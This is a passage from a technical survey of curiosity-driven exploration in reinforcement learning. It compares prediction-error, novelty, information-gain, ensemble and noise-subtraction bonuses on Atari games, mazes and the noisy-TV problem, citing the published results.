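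To compare random network distillation with ordinary prediction error, the researchers kept the rest of their system the same and had the predictor forecast the target's output for the next observation, given the current one and the action. On *Montezuma's Revenge* this version averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for random network distillation. The forecasting agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through, and its error there never fell. The earlier study of 54 environments had needed an artificial television to produce this trap, but here it arose in an ordinary game with slightly unreliable controls.

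Burda and colleagues also let the agent's curiosity return continue past the end of each game. A player who dies attempting a difficult jump to a secret room loses little except the time it takes to replay familiar rooms. If the curiosity return stopped at "game over", the agent would treat death as the loss of all future novelty and become too cautious. The researchers still ended the return from the game's own score there, since otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and start again. Without any reward from the game's score, the agent still found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21.

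When the game score was also used as a reward, the method's average score was above the human average of 4,753. One of the longer runs visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached 17,500 points. On *Pitfall!*, a game with very rare rewards, the method found no positive reward.

Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often stayed near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive. The method also did not lead the agent to plan. The level has four keys and six doors, and its last room lies behind two locked doors. To get in, the agent must save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, which means giving up immediate rewards. The bonus was too small to make up for that loss, and the agent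 saved the keys only rarely, by chance.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two further weaknesses. The random target needs careful initialisation, and the bonus fades over time because the predictor eventually copies the target well everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, and uses statistics of the draws to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states.

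### Remembering the current episode

A bonus that fades over the agent's whole lifetime has a drawback even without noise. Once a corridor is familiar, the agent gets no bonus for walking down it again, even if there is an unopened door at the far end. One remedy is to reset the record of visited states between episodes, so that the agent is rewarded for covering ground in every episode.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, built such a memory but treated an observation as new if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from anything already in memory. Changing the channel on a television takes one step, so the new picture is close to the old one however different it looks.

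The agent has no map from which to compute distances, so the program trains a network to estimate them. The training examples are pairs of observations from the agent's own history, labeled "near" if they are a few steps apart and "far" if they are much further apart. During an episode, the network compares each new observation with those in memory, and the bonus is larger when none of them is near. The agent stores the observation only if the bonus passes a threshold. Otherwise, memory would always contain the previous observation, and every new one would be near something.

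The method was tested in randomly generated 3D mazes, with hundreds of levels for training and hundreds of others for testing. In a maze with very rare rewards, an agent with no bonus scored 8.6, one with the intrinsic curiosity module 11.2, and one with the reachability memory 24.7. A version that kept retraining its distance network during play reached 40.5. The agent with the curiosity module ran into a form of the noisy-TV problem. It learned to keep firing its gun until the ammunition ran out, because each shot changed the picture in a way that was hard to predict. When the firing action was removed, it tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures.

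In another test, the researchers covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. The average scores on one of the easier mazes were as follows.

| Method | No television | Static changing at every step | Static changing on command | 30 pictures, changing on command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Curiosity module | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
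| Reachability memory | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| Reachability memory, retrained during play | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 |

With a television in view, both versions of the memory bonus still outscored the other two methods, but every method's score fell considerably. The agent without a bonus lost more than half of its score, although it had no curiosity reward to trap it. Part of the loss therefore comes from the screen making the task itself harder to learn.

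*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combined an episodic memory with the count formula and random network distillation. Within an episode, the agent's bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n measures how many similar observations are already in memory. To compute n, the program finds the stored observations nearest to the new one and adds up their similarity to it. The features it compares come from a network trained to guess the agent's actions, as in the curiosity module. The program then multiplies the bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on the copying error of random network distillation. This multiplier fades as the agent gains experience, but the episodic bonus doesn't, because it starts again with each episode.

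Because this bonus never disappears, it could permanently distort the agent's play. The researchers therefore trained one network to follow 32 policies, each giving the bonus a different weight β between 0 and 0.3. The policy with β = 0 plays only for the score, but it benefits from what the others learn because they all share the same network parameters. Each policy trains only on its own experience, because adding experience from the others slightly lowered the average score on games that are hard to explore. On *Pong*, an agent with a single exploring policy scored −9.4, while the version with 32 policies scored 19.6, close to the 20.9 of the agent without any bonus.

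Their disco maze experiment tests a problem that random network distillation leaves unsolved. The agent moves around a grid of 21 by 21 squares, and at every step each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random, so the agent almost never sees the same image twice. An agent using random network distillation and one whose memory used untrained features both learned to avoid the walls, which end the episode, but then moved back and forth between squares because each step gave them a new pattern of colours. With features trained to predict its actions, the agent explored the maze branch by branch, backing out of dead ends. The colours don't depend on what the agent does, so these features leave them out. Noise that the agent can switch with a remote control would still get through, as it did in the earlier maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found that other methods thought to be immune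 to noise can be trapped too.

A milder version of this problem occurred on *Pitfall!*, where the screen shows a running timer. The researchers suspect that the changing digits made familiar rooms look new. A single exploring policy scored 15,200 points on *Pitfall!* without the random network's multiplier and 9,400 with it. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the multiplier raised the score from 3,000 to 8,700.

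*ELEMENT* (2024) also separates lifetime and episodic rewards but calculates both differently. Its lifetime reward is the distance from a state to its nearest neighbours among all states seen so far. Its episodic reward depends on the entropy of the episodes containing that state, which measures how varied they were.

### Remembering surprises

The method in *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) stores past prediction errors rather than visited states, as the methods above do. The error of a world model or random-network predictor is a list of numbers, the difference between its output and the right answer. Most methods reward the agent according to the overall size of this error. Le and colleagues keep the whole list and reward the agent according to how much it differs from earlier errors.

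The system from Le and colleagues has two parts. A short-term memory stores the errors from the current episode and combines them into the closest match it can make to each new error. An autoencoder, which learns across episodes, then tries to reproduce both the new error and its match. The worse the reproduction, the larger the agent's reward. An error that keeps recurring in the same form soon earns little reward, however large it is. Pure static has no recurring form to remember, but Le and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder can learn to pass such input straight through, which would also keep the reward low.

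The test used a randomly laid out 3D maze in which the agent earns 1 for finding a red box. One of its four actions is to watch a television, which it can do anywhere in the maze and which shows a new image of white noise each time. Over five runs, adding the surprise memory to random network distillation raised the average return by about 25%, to about 0.9. An agent with no curiosity bonus did almost as well, at 0.85, and outperformed every other curiosity method tested.

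Noise still gave both versions of the agent the highest reward of all the sights the researchers measured. The agent with the surprise memory watched it less because the reward for noise fell relative to other rewards, and the reward for seeing the red box rose. The same paper describes a case in which novelty itself was the problem. In a small grid world with lava, an agent with no bonus scored 78 out of 100, while one with random network distillation scored 25. Le and colleagues attribute the low score to the states near lava, which are hard to predict and often fatal. Adding the surprise memory raised the score to 71.

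### What *Montezuma's Revenge* measured

Much of this work used the same game as its yardstick, and the published scores rose steadily.

| Study | Bonus | Frames of play | Score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bellemare and colleagues, 2016 | Pseudo-count | 100 million | 6,600 (one run) |
| Burda and colleagues, 2018 | Random network distillation | 1.97 billion | 8,152 (average) |
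| Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020 | Episodic memory with random network | 35 billion | 10,400 (average) |
| Le and colleagues, 2024 | Surprise memory with random network | 200 million | about 10,000 (average) |

Later methods have surpassed these scores. In 2019, Go-Explore, which stores promising places and returns to them before exploring further, reached 400,000 points. In 2020, Agent57, a successor to *Never Give Up* from largely the same team, outperformed the human benchmark on the Atari games. More recent papers still use the game, but mainly to compare bonuses after a fixed amount of play, so a higher score means faster learning.

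The table also mixes several effects, because the agents differ in their learning algorithms and in how long they trained, by a factor of 350 between the first row and the third. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences by testing each bonus on the same strong agent, Rainbow. The bonuses were two kinds of pseudo-count, random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module. For comparison, they also ran Rainbow without a bonus, using either ε-greedy exploration or noisy networks, which add adjustable randomness to the agent's weights. The researchers tuned the strength of each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was usual, and ran each version for 200 million frames per game.

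On that game, pseudo-counts and random network distillation both averaged close to 5,000 points, well above ε-greedy. The curiosity module did only slightly better than the agents without a bonus. The newer methods had no advantage over the 2016 pseudo-count, which suggests that much of the apparent progress since then came from better agents and longer training.

The gains did not carry over to the six other Atari games known for rare rewards, where ε-greedy did about as well as every bonus, and clearly better on *Gravitar*. Those games had earned their reputation because an older agent failed at them, but Rainbow did not. Over all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much, and only the noisy networks gave a consistent improvement. After 50 million frames, the simpler pseudo-count had raised the score on *Seaquest* from about 4,900 to 19,200 but cut the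 score on *Robotank* from 62 to under 5.

Neither tuning the bonuses on five other games nor training for a billion frames changed the overall result. After the longer training, only random network distillation had improved further on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers suspect that Rainbow already provides some of the bonuses' benefit because it replays rare and important experiences more often, so the agent can learn from one lucky discovery without having to repeat it.

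To isolate the effect of each bonus, Ali Taïga and colleagues left out the other techniques introduced with it, such as the separate handling of the curiosity return in random network distillation. That is the right way to measure what a bonus contributes by itself, but it puts the newer methods at a disadvantage, because some bonuses may work well only with those techniques.

The comparison in *Never Give Up* between the full system and its base agent can be read as a partial answer. The full system scored 10,400 to the base agent's 2,300 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 8,400 to roughly zero on *Pitfall!*, and 100,000 to 32,500 on *Private Eye*. The two were nearly level on *Gravitar*, and the base agent was ahead on *Solaris* and *Venture*. So a well-built novelty bonus did help beyond *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in only about half of these games, which were chosen because they are hard to explore.

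## Rewarding information gain

An agent rewarded for prediction errors or rare observations can collect reward without learning anything. Rewarding information gain avoids this because an observation that doesn't change the agent's beliefs gives no reward, however surprising or unfamiliar it is.

### Measuring a change in belief

As before, θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, h for everything the agent has observed so far, and s for the next observation. The agent gives each possible θ a probability and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees s. Then

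information gain = D(after ‖ before) = Σ p(θ | h, s) · log₂ [ p(θ | h, s) / p(θ | h) ]

where the sum runs over every possible θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

Before the first toss, the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the toss comes up tails, the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. If it comes up heads, the probability of a two-headed coin rises only to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of 1/4, so the average gain is 0.31 bits, which is the part of the expected surprisal that is not noise.

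If every θ gives the observation the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and the information gain is log₂ 1 = 0. The television in the hall gives no information gain because the agent already knows its odds. Opening each unopened door still gives 2 bits, so an agent rewarded for information gain opens all eight, after which no observation earns it any reward.

### A television with unknown odds

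An agent rarely knows the odds in advance. Suppose it knows that the television has 16 pictures but not how often each one appears, and starts with a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of 16 odds as equally likely. The first picture it sees has a surprisal of 4 bits, of which 3.43 bits is noise, averaged over all the possible odds. The remaining 0.57 bits, approximately, is the expected information gain about the odds.

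The agent still opens the doors first, at 2 bits each, and then turns to the television. Its expected gain is about 0.54 bits on the second look, 0.09 after 100 looks and 0.01 after 1,000. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and an exit reward of 1, each extra step in the hall reduces the discounted exit reward by 0.01, so the agent leaves when the gain falls below 0.1 bits. That happens after about 90 looks at the television, compared with about 2,400 for the agent rewarded by counts. However, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus shrinking this fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

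How quickly the gain fades also depends on what the agent considers possible. Suppose the television shows 64 random black or white pixels. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of all 2⁶⁴ pictures, almost every look shows a new picture and raises the estimated probability of that picture. The gain stays at about 0.61 bits per look for longer than any agent could watch. If the agent instead assumes that each pixel has its own unknown chance of being white, the first look gives nearly 18 bits, more than all eight doors together, and the television gives more information per look than an unopened door for about 20 looks. Information gain therefore protects the agent from noise, but only as fast as the agent's assumptions let it learn the probabilities.

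### From experimental design to curiosity

The idea of measuring information gain is older than reinforcement learning. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much information it is expected to provide about an unknown quantity. In 1992 David MacKay applied the same idea to a learning program that chooses its own data.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) turned information gain into a reward in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. Their agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the fractions as estimated probabilities. In one version, the reward is the total change in those estimates after each step. An action with a single possible outcome earns nothing, because its estimate is always 1. An action with ten equally likely outcomes keeps earning a reward, but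 the reward shrinks to about 0.018 after 100 tries and 0.0018 after 1,000. This reward measures the change in one best estimate rather than in a distribution of beliefs, but it shrinks at the same rate as information gain.

They tested it in a row of ten states with ten actions each. In the first nine states, nine actions do nothing and the tenth moves the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sends the agent to a random state. The agent learned to go straight to the last state, much as an agent rewarded for surprisal would. This was the right strategy here because that state's transition probabilities were almost all there was to learn. Random exploration had the more accurate model for about the first 8,000 steps, while the agent was still finding out where it could learn. After 262,144 steps, the agent's total error was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for random exploration.

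In a version with 100 states, the agent needed 26 million steps to build a nearly complete model, and random exploration needed 1.6 billion. Storck and colleagues compared their method only with random exploration. They also report that in another environment, curiosity slowed down an agent that had a task.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi later called the KL divergence between new and old beliefs Bayesian surprise, in work on what attracts human attention. The name can mislead, because static has very high surprisal but no Bayesian surprise once the viewer knows the probability of each pattern.

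Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, proposed a related reward for making the agent's current state and action informative about the next state. Their example has two states. In one, the agent's choice to stay or switch always works, and in the other the next state is a coin toss whatever it does. When in the reliable state, the best curious policy chooses to stay only three quarters of the time, so it keeps visiting the unreliable one. The reward is calculated from the true odds, so an agent that already knew them would get the same reward. Unlike information gain, it does not shrink as the agent learns.

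### Beliefs held in a neural network

Tracking a probability for every possible θ is easy for a coin but infeasible for the weights of a neural network. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the distribution with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a mean and a width instead of a single value. After each step, the program calculates how far the new observation would move the means and widths, and rewards the agent with the KL divergence between the new and old distributions over the weights. If a weight's width stays at 0.5 and its mean moves by 0.1, that weight adds ½ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, to the reward.

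This calculation involves several shortcuts:

- The network treats its weights as independent, so it can't represent a belief such as "one of these two weights is large, but not both".
- The program estimates each update with a single step, because finding the exact new beliefs would take too long.
- The program divides each gain by the median of recent gains. If every gain falls tenfold, the reward stays about the same, so the bonus no longer fades by itself as the agent learns. What remains is a comparison between places.

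Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated physics tasks. In three of them, the agent got a reward only on reaching a goal, such as driving a weak car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for the network's prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. VIME did not help on a simple balancing task that the agent could solve without exploring.

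VIME's advantage over counting is less clear. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), VIME outperformed a method that counts visits to groups of similar states on one task, matched it on another and did worse on a third. None of the tasks contained anything like the noisy TV, so the good results show that the approximation finds unfamiliar places but don't show whether it ignores noise. The state in the largest task consisted of only 33 numbers, far fewer than an image has.

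### Disagreement among several models

A way to estimate ignorance with less computation is to train several world models and compare their predictions. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the models' predictions.

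The five models' predictions differ where the agent has little data and converge where it has plenty, even if the outcome is random. If they are trained to minimise squared error on coin tosses, all five learn to predict the average, 0.5. After n tosses, the variance between their predictions is about 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses, while the prediction error is still 0.25.

To test this, Pathak and colleagues built a small environment from images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by another 0 and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s no matter how much data the agent had, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In the maze with a television and a remote control, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when the television was absent, and better when it was present. It also did better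 on Atari games in which the previous action was repeated half the time.

The disagreement reward doesn't depend on what happens next, so the program can calculate it before the agent acts and adjust the policy directly to increase it. A robot arm trained this way touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its test moves, against 17% for random moves and 1% for an arm trained by reinforcement learning on prediction error. The two trained arms differed in both reward and training method, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that disagreement is the better reward.

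Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, showed how disagreement relates to information gain. Their method, Plan2Explore, treats its five models as equally likely hypotheses about the world. Expected information gain is then the total uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average noise the models predict. Every model assumes the same fixed amount of noise everywhere, so the second term is constant and can be ignored. The first term is large when the models' predictions are far apart, so Plan2Explore uses the variance between the predictions as a proxy for it.

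Assuming a fixed noise level makes disagreement a less accurate measure of information gain when noise varies. If the agent's uncertainty about an average has variance v and the noise around that average has variance σ², and both are Gaussian, one observation yields ½·log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits. With v = 1, that is 0.5 bits if σ² = 1 but only 0.007 bits if σ² = 100. Disagreement measures v alone, so the reward is the same in both cases. It falls roughly as σ²/n after n visits, so it takes 100 times as many visits to reach the same level in the noisier case. An agent rewarded for disagreement eventually leaves a television, but it stays longer the noisier the picture is. Disagreement also misses anything the agent could learn about the noise beyond its average. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures information gain about the mean prediction.

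Models also agree when they share a limitation. If the television repeats the pictures A, B, A, C, five models that remember only the last picture will all learn to predict the average of B and C after A. The reward then disappears and the agent is free to leave, even though there was a pattern to find.

The amount of computation an ensemble needs depends on its design. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* used full-sized models, and *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for such an ensemble, compared with 2.65 million for one prediction model. Plan2Explore keeps one large world model and adds five small networks that each predict one step ahead.

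Plan2Explore also trains its policy on imagined sequences inside the world model, so the agent can head for places where it predicts the five networks will disagree. Most curious agents receive their reward after reaching a place, when it is already less new. A version of Plan2Explore that looked only one step beyond past experience did worse.

The researchers let the agent explore by controlling simulated bodies from camera images, with no task. They then gave it a reward function and trained a policy for that reward entirely in imagination. Across 20 tasks, Plan2Explore nearly matched Dreamer, which had received the task's reward throughout. When Dreamer had practised only running forward with a simulated cheetah, it did no better than random exploration at running backward or flipping, while Plan2Explore managed all of these tasks. The benchmark tasks contain little noise, so they test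 planning and the value of broad exploration more than resistance to noise.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists asked what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if knowledge were its only goal. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* removes the external reward, so the agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. Because the agent has nothing to exploit, it does not face the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting.

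The first version used surprisal as the reward. If every environment the agent considers possible is deterministic, each one either predicts an observation with certainty or rules it out. The agent can then be surprised only because it is unsure which environment it is in, and the observation eliminates some of the possibilities. Surprisal therefore measures exactly how much the agent learns.

That no longer holds once the agent also considers random environments, where surprisal includes noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore replaced surprisal with information gain. They prove that this agent learns the true environment well enough to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could never leave, because an agent stuck in one place has little left to learn.

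According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both versions eventually behave optimally in deterministic computable environments. An online demonstration, *Monte Carlo AIXI*, runs both in a small grid with one tile that produces random observations. The surprisal seekers stay at the tile and fail to explore, while the information seeker ignores it. The demonstration's reward is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which equals the KL divergence on average but not in each case. If new evidence lowers an agent's confidence in something from 90% to 50%, the KL divergence is 0.74 bits but the entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so the demonstration's formula would give the agent a negative reward for a useful correction.

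The agent succeeds in the grid because the programmers gave it a short list of possible worlds that includes the real one. Nobody can compute the sum over all computable environments, so these agents show what the right objective is but not how to calculate it.

### What a frozen sequence model can compute

A newer approach avoids updating a world model by using a sequence model, a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. Such a model can learn in context, meaning that its predictions improve as it reads more of a sequence while its weights stay frozen. If it has trained on records from many environments, it can learn about a new one without further training. Elmoznino and colleagues asked which curiosity rewards such a model can supply, and whether any of them equals information gain.

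They assume an ideal model that predicts exactly as Bayes' rule would. It outputs the probability of an observation given a context, and the program may edit the context, for example by masking one observation. But the model doesn't output its beliefs about θ, so the program can't calculate information gain directly. They compare three main rewards.

| Reward | How the program computes it | Can a frozen model supply it? | Average value when actions change the state | Average value when they don't |
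| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | Probability of the new observation | Yes | Gain plus noise | Gain plus noise |
| Hindsight | How much better the model predicts the same step after learning from it | Only when actions don't change the state | Not available | Gain or slightly more |
| Later improvement | How much better the model predicts all later observations with this one in its context than with it masked | Yes | Gain plus one error term and minus another | Gain or slightly less |

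Hindsight is another form of Schmidhuber's learning progress. The model must predict the same step again after learning its result. But once the result is in the context, the agent has moved to a new state, and the model predicts what follows that state instead.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward formula that uses a finite number of the model's probabilities, there is an environment where the reward's average differs from the information gain.

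A simplified version of the proof uses a light that flips between on and off with probability θ at each step. In one world, θ is known to be 0.25. In another, it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A reward based on a single step is the same in both worlds, because the overall chance of a flip is 0.25 in each. But there is nothing to learn about θ in the first world, while the first step in the second gives 0.09 bits of information on average. A reward based on longer sequences can differ between these two worlds, but for any fixed length there is another pair of worlds where sequences of that length are equally likely and the information gain differs. The theorem shows only that each formula fails in at least one environment, so a reward that doesn't measure information gain exactly may still be useful in most environments.

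The later-improvement reward, which the paper introduces, can still reward noise in practice. Successive states are linked even when the agent knows all the rules, so seeing one helps to predict the next. Suppose the television showed each random picture for two steps. Seeing a new picture would let the model predict the picture at the next step with certainty, and the agent would earn 4 bits without learning anything about the hall. Comparing only predictions far in the future removes this effect in the limit, but the model would then have to predict across a long stretch it can't see, which sequence models do poorly.

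The results are better when an action's outcome depends on θ and the action but not on the current state. This is true of a series of independent laboratory trials, and of the original hall, where what the agent sees depends only on where it looks. As the sequence grows, the later-improvement reward then approaches the information gain from below, provided the later observations eventually reveal θ. Hindsight also becomes computable, because the program can use the model to predict what would happen if the agent repeated its last action.

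In the hall, hindsight gives 2 bits for opening a door and 0 for watching a television with known odds, and both equal the information gain. When the odds are unknown, the first look at the television raises the probability of its picture from 1/16 to 2/17, so hindsight gives 0.91 bits, more than the true gain of 0.57. Rewarding later improvement can underestimate the gain instead. If the agent opens a door only once, that look earns nothing, because no later prediction depends on what the agent saw.

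The experiments used three environments, all of this more favourable type. In the first, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function on a plane divided into a checkerboard of noisy and quiet tiles. As the agent trained on surprisal, its reward rose steadily but it learned less and less, until it did worse than choosing points at random. Agents trained on hindsight or later improvement did as well as one trained directly on the quality of its final predictions.

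The second was the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, and the third was *Alchemy*, in which the agent works out how potions transform stones. Without noise, all three rewards were competitive in *Mastermind*, and hindsight trailed a little in *Alchemy*. The researchers then added noise. In *Mastermind*, for example, the game replaced one chosen colour with a random colour whenever the agent guessed it. With noise, surprisal did worse than random choice in both games, while the other two rewards still performed well.

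These results fit the theory well, but they do not test the harder case in which actions change the state, where the theory predicts problems. They also depend on a model trained on the kind of environment in which it will be used. Elmoznino and colleagues trained theirs on records of random actions, but a curious policy soon stops acting at random. As it gets better at finding informative observations, it moves further from the data that made the model's predictions reliable.

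## Subtracting noise and rewarding learning progress

On average, surprisal is information gain plus noise. An agent that could estimate the noise could subtract it from its prediction error, leaving only the error that comes from ignorance. Alternatively, it could reward itself only when its prediction error falls, because training never makes noise easier to predict. Either method needs only one world model and a small addition to it, which takes much less computation than tracking the agent's beliefs about every possible environment.

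### Predicting the size of the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, take the subtraction route. An early version of the work, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, starts from a standard result in statistics:

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

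Bias is the error from a model too simple for its task, such as one that remembers only the last picture when the television repeats the sequence A, B, A, C. Variance is the error from having seen too little data, and it is the part a curious agent should look for.

The method estimates the noise with a network that has two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts a variance v for each number in it, meaning how far off the prediction is likely to be. For each number, training minimises

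loss = error² / v + λ · log v

A large v shrinks the first term but raises the second, so training pushes v up only where errors stay large. The loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. The intrinsic reward is then

r_intrinsic = error² − η · v

added up over the whole observation. With λ and η both set to 1, a fair coin has an average squared error of 0.25 and v settles at 0.25, so the average reward is zero.

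The network fits v to whatever error it sees, whether the error comes from noise or from ignorance. The reward for a new place is therefore high only if v is still too low there, for example because the agent has mostly seen places with little noise. An agent that has just left a noisy room might still predict a high v in the next room and get little reward there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise from ignorance, and that variance estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar data.

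### Traps for methods that seemed immune

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four or six rooms. One otherwise useless action switched on a television, which filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without the television, agents rewarded for prediction error, with or without noise subtraction, visited more states than agents with no bonus. With the television, plain prediction error failed and random network distillation did poorly, while ensembles and the agent that subtracted noise kept exploring.

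Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in two video games, *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with an extra action that replaced the next frame with random greyscale photographs. Agents using inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation and ensembles all got stuck. Ensembles did even worse in *Mario* when the screen showed pure static instead of photographs. The researchers suggest that methods like these fail when the trap contains many new states. That would make sense for an ensemble, because after each random picture the models have to predict from an image that none of them has seen, so they disagree again.

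The subtracting agent kept playing the game when the television was present. When there was no television, inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation did better than the subtracting agent, which had to predict raw pixels.

The results also depend on λ and η. In the two video games, the researchers used λ = 1 and η = 2, so the agent lost reward for visiting noise it had already learned to expect. This penalty could discourage an agent from crossing a noisy room to reach a quiet one. In the grid world with the television on, an agent running an early version of the code visited 92 new states when λ was 0.1, but only 5 when λ was 1. Without the television, it visited 100 and 85, respectively.

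Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the grid world's observations, which consist mostly of empty cells. Another possible cause is that they clipped negative rewards to zero in the grid world. Clipping makes a reward that averages zero on noise average more than zero, so the agent is again rewarded for watching the television. With λ = 0.1, v settles at about ten times the average squared error, so nearly all rewards from noise are negative before clipping.

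One of their traps was already part of the Atari game *Bank Heist*, with no television added. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks or the explosions. Adding variance subtraction to the same features kept the agent out of the trap. The version that predicted pixels explored well in four runs out of five. It learned that the police leave a car alone if it never robs a bank, so its games became extremely long. In the fifth run, the agent lost its incentive to explore and stopped.

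### Explaining an outcome after the fact

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) argues that the reward should measure how much of an outcome remains unexplained once the agent knows how the chance events turned out. This doesn't require estimating the size of the noise. In the paper's example, a player bets on six in a hidden dice roll and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but a player who knows the rules can explain it afterwards by inferring that the die showed another number, while a player who doesn't know the rules can't.

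The agent has to infer the chance events. A generator network takes the state, the action and the outcome and produces a vector z. A second network, the reconstructor, predicts the outcome from the state, the action and z. The reconstruction error is one part of the reward.

By itself this would fail, because the generator could copy the whole outcome into z. The reconstruction would then be perfect and the agent would never be curious about anything. So the reward has another part, which measures how much z depends on the state and action:

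r_intrinsic = (1/λ) · ‖outcome − reconstruction‖² + log [ p(z | state, action) / p(z) ]

The networks learn to minimize this sum while the policy learns to maximize it. In the hall with eight doors, z could be a random number from 1 to 16 that identifies which picture the television showed. When the agent opens a door, the generator can still produce a random number, which the reconstructor ignores, so z has the same distribution whatever the agent does. The picture behind door three never changes. If z encoded that picture, it would depend on which door the agent had opened, and the second term would reward the agent. Once the reconstructor has learned the picture, z no longer needs to encode it, and the reward disappears.

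Jarrett and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, this reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the true probabilities of the outcomes and the model's. Surprisal is also at least that large, but it never falls below the entropy of the noise. The hindsight reward falls to zero, provided the networks can represent the world exactly and training finds the best weights. In practice, the program has to estimate the second term by training another network to tell the z of one step from those of other steps, and with finite data the estimate tends to be too low. z can then carry information the agent could have learned to predict, and the agent gets too little reward for learning it.

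They added the idea to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity method that rewards the agent for errors in predicting learned features, and compared the versions with and without it. The first test was a small maze in which the agent sees only the squares around it and has to pass four blocks.

- With no noise, both versions got past all four blocks.
- When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two. The hindsight version and random network distillation explored the whole maze.
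- When a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, only the hindsight version still explored fully, after a slightly slower start.
- When the agent could switch on the pixels by doing nothing, BYOL-Explore did nothing, over and over. Random network distillation also suffered badly, and the hindsight version did as well as without noise.

In *Bank Heist*, the hindsight version scored far more than BYOL-Explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. Trained on curiosity alone, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress there, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without the random repeats, the game is nearly deterministic, and the two did equally well. These experiments used three runs per method. In a broader test on ten Atari games, with one run each, the hindsight version did better in most of them.

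### Schmidhuber's confidence module

Rewarding improvement goes back to Schmidhuber's second design of 1991, which added a confidence module to predict the size of the world model's error in a given situation. After each step, the program trains the world model on what happened and the confidence module on the resulting error. The reward is the module's estimate of the error before this training minus its estimate afterwards, so it is positive when the world model seems to have become more reliable and negative when it seems to have become less reliable.

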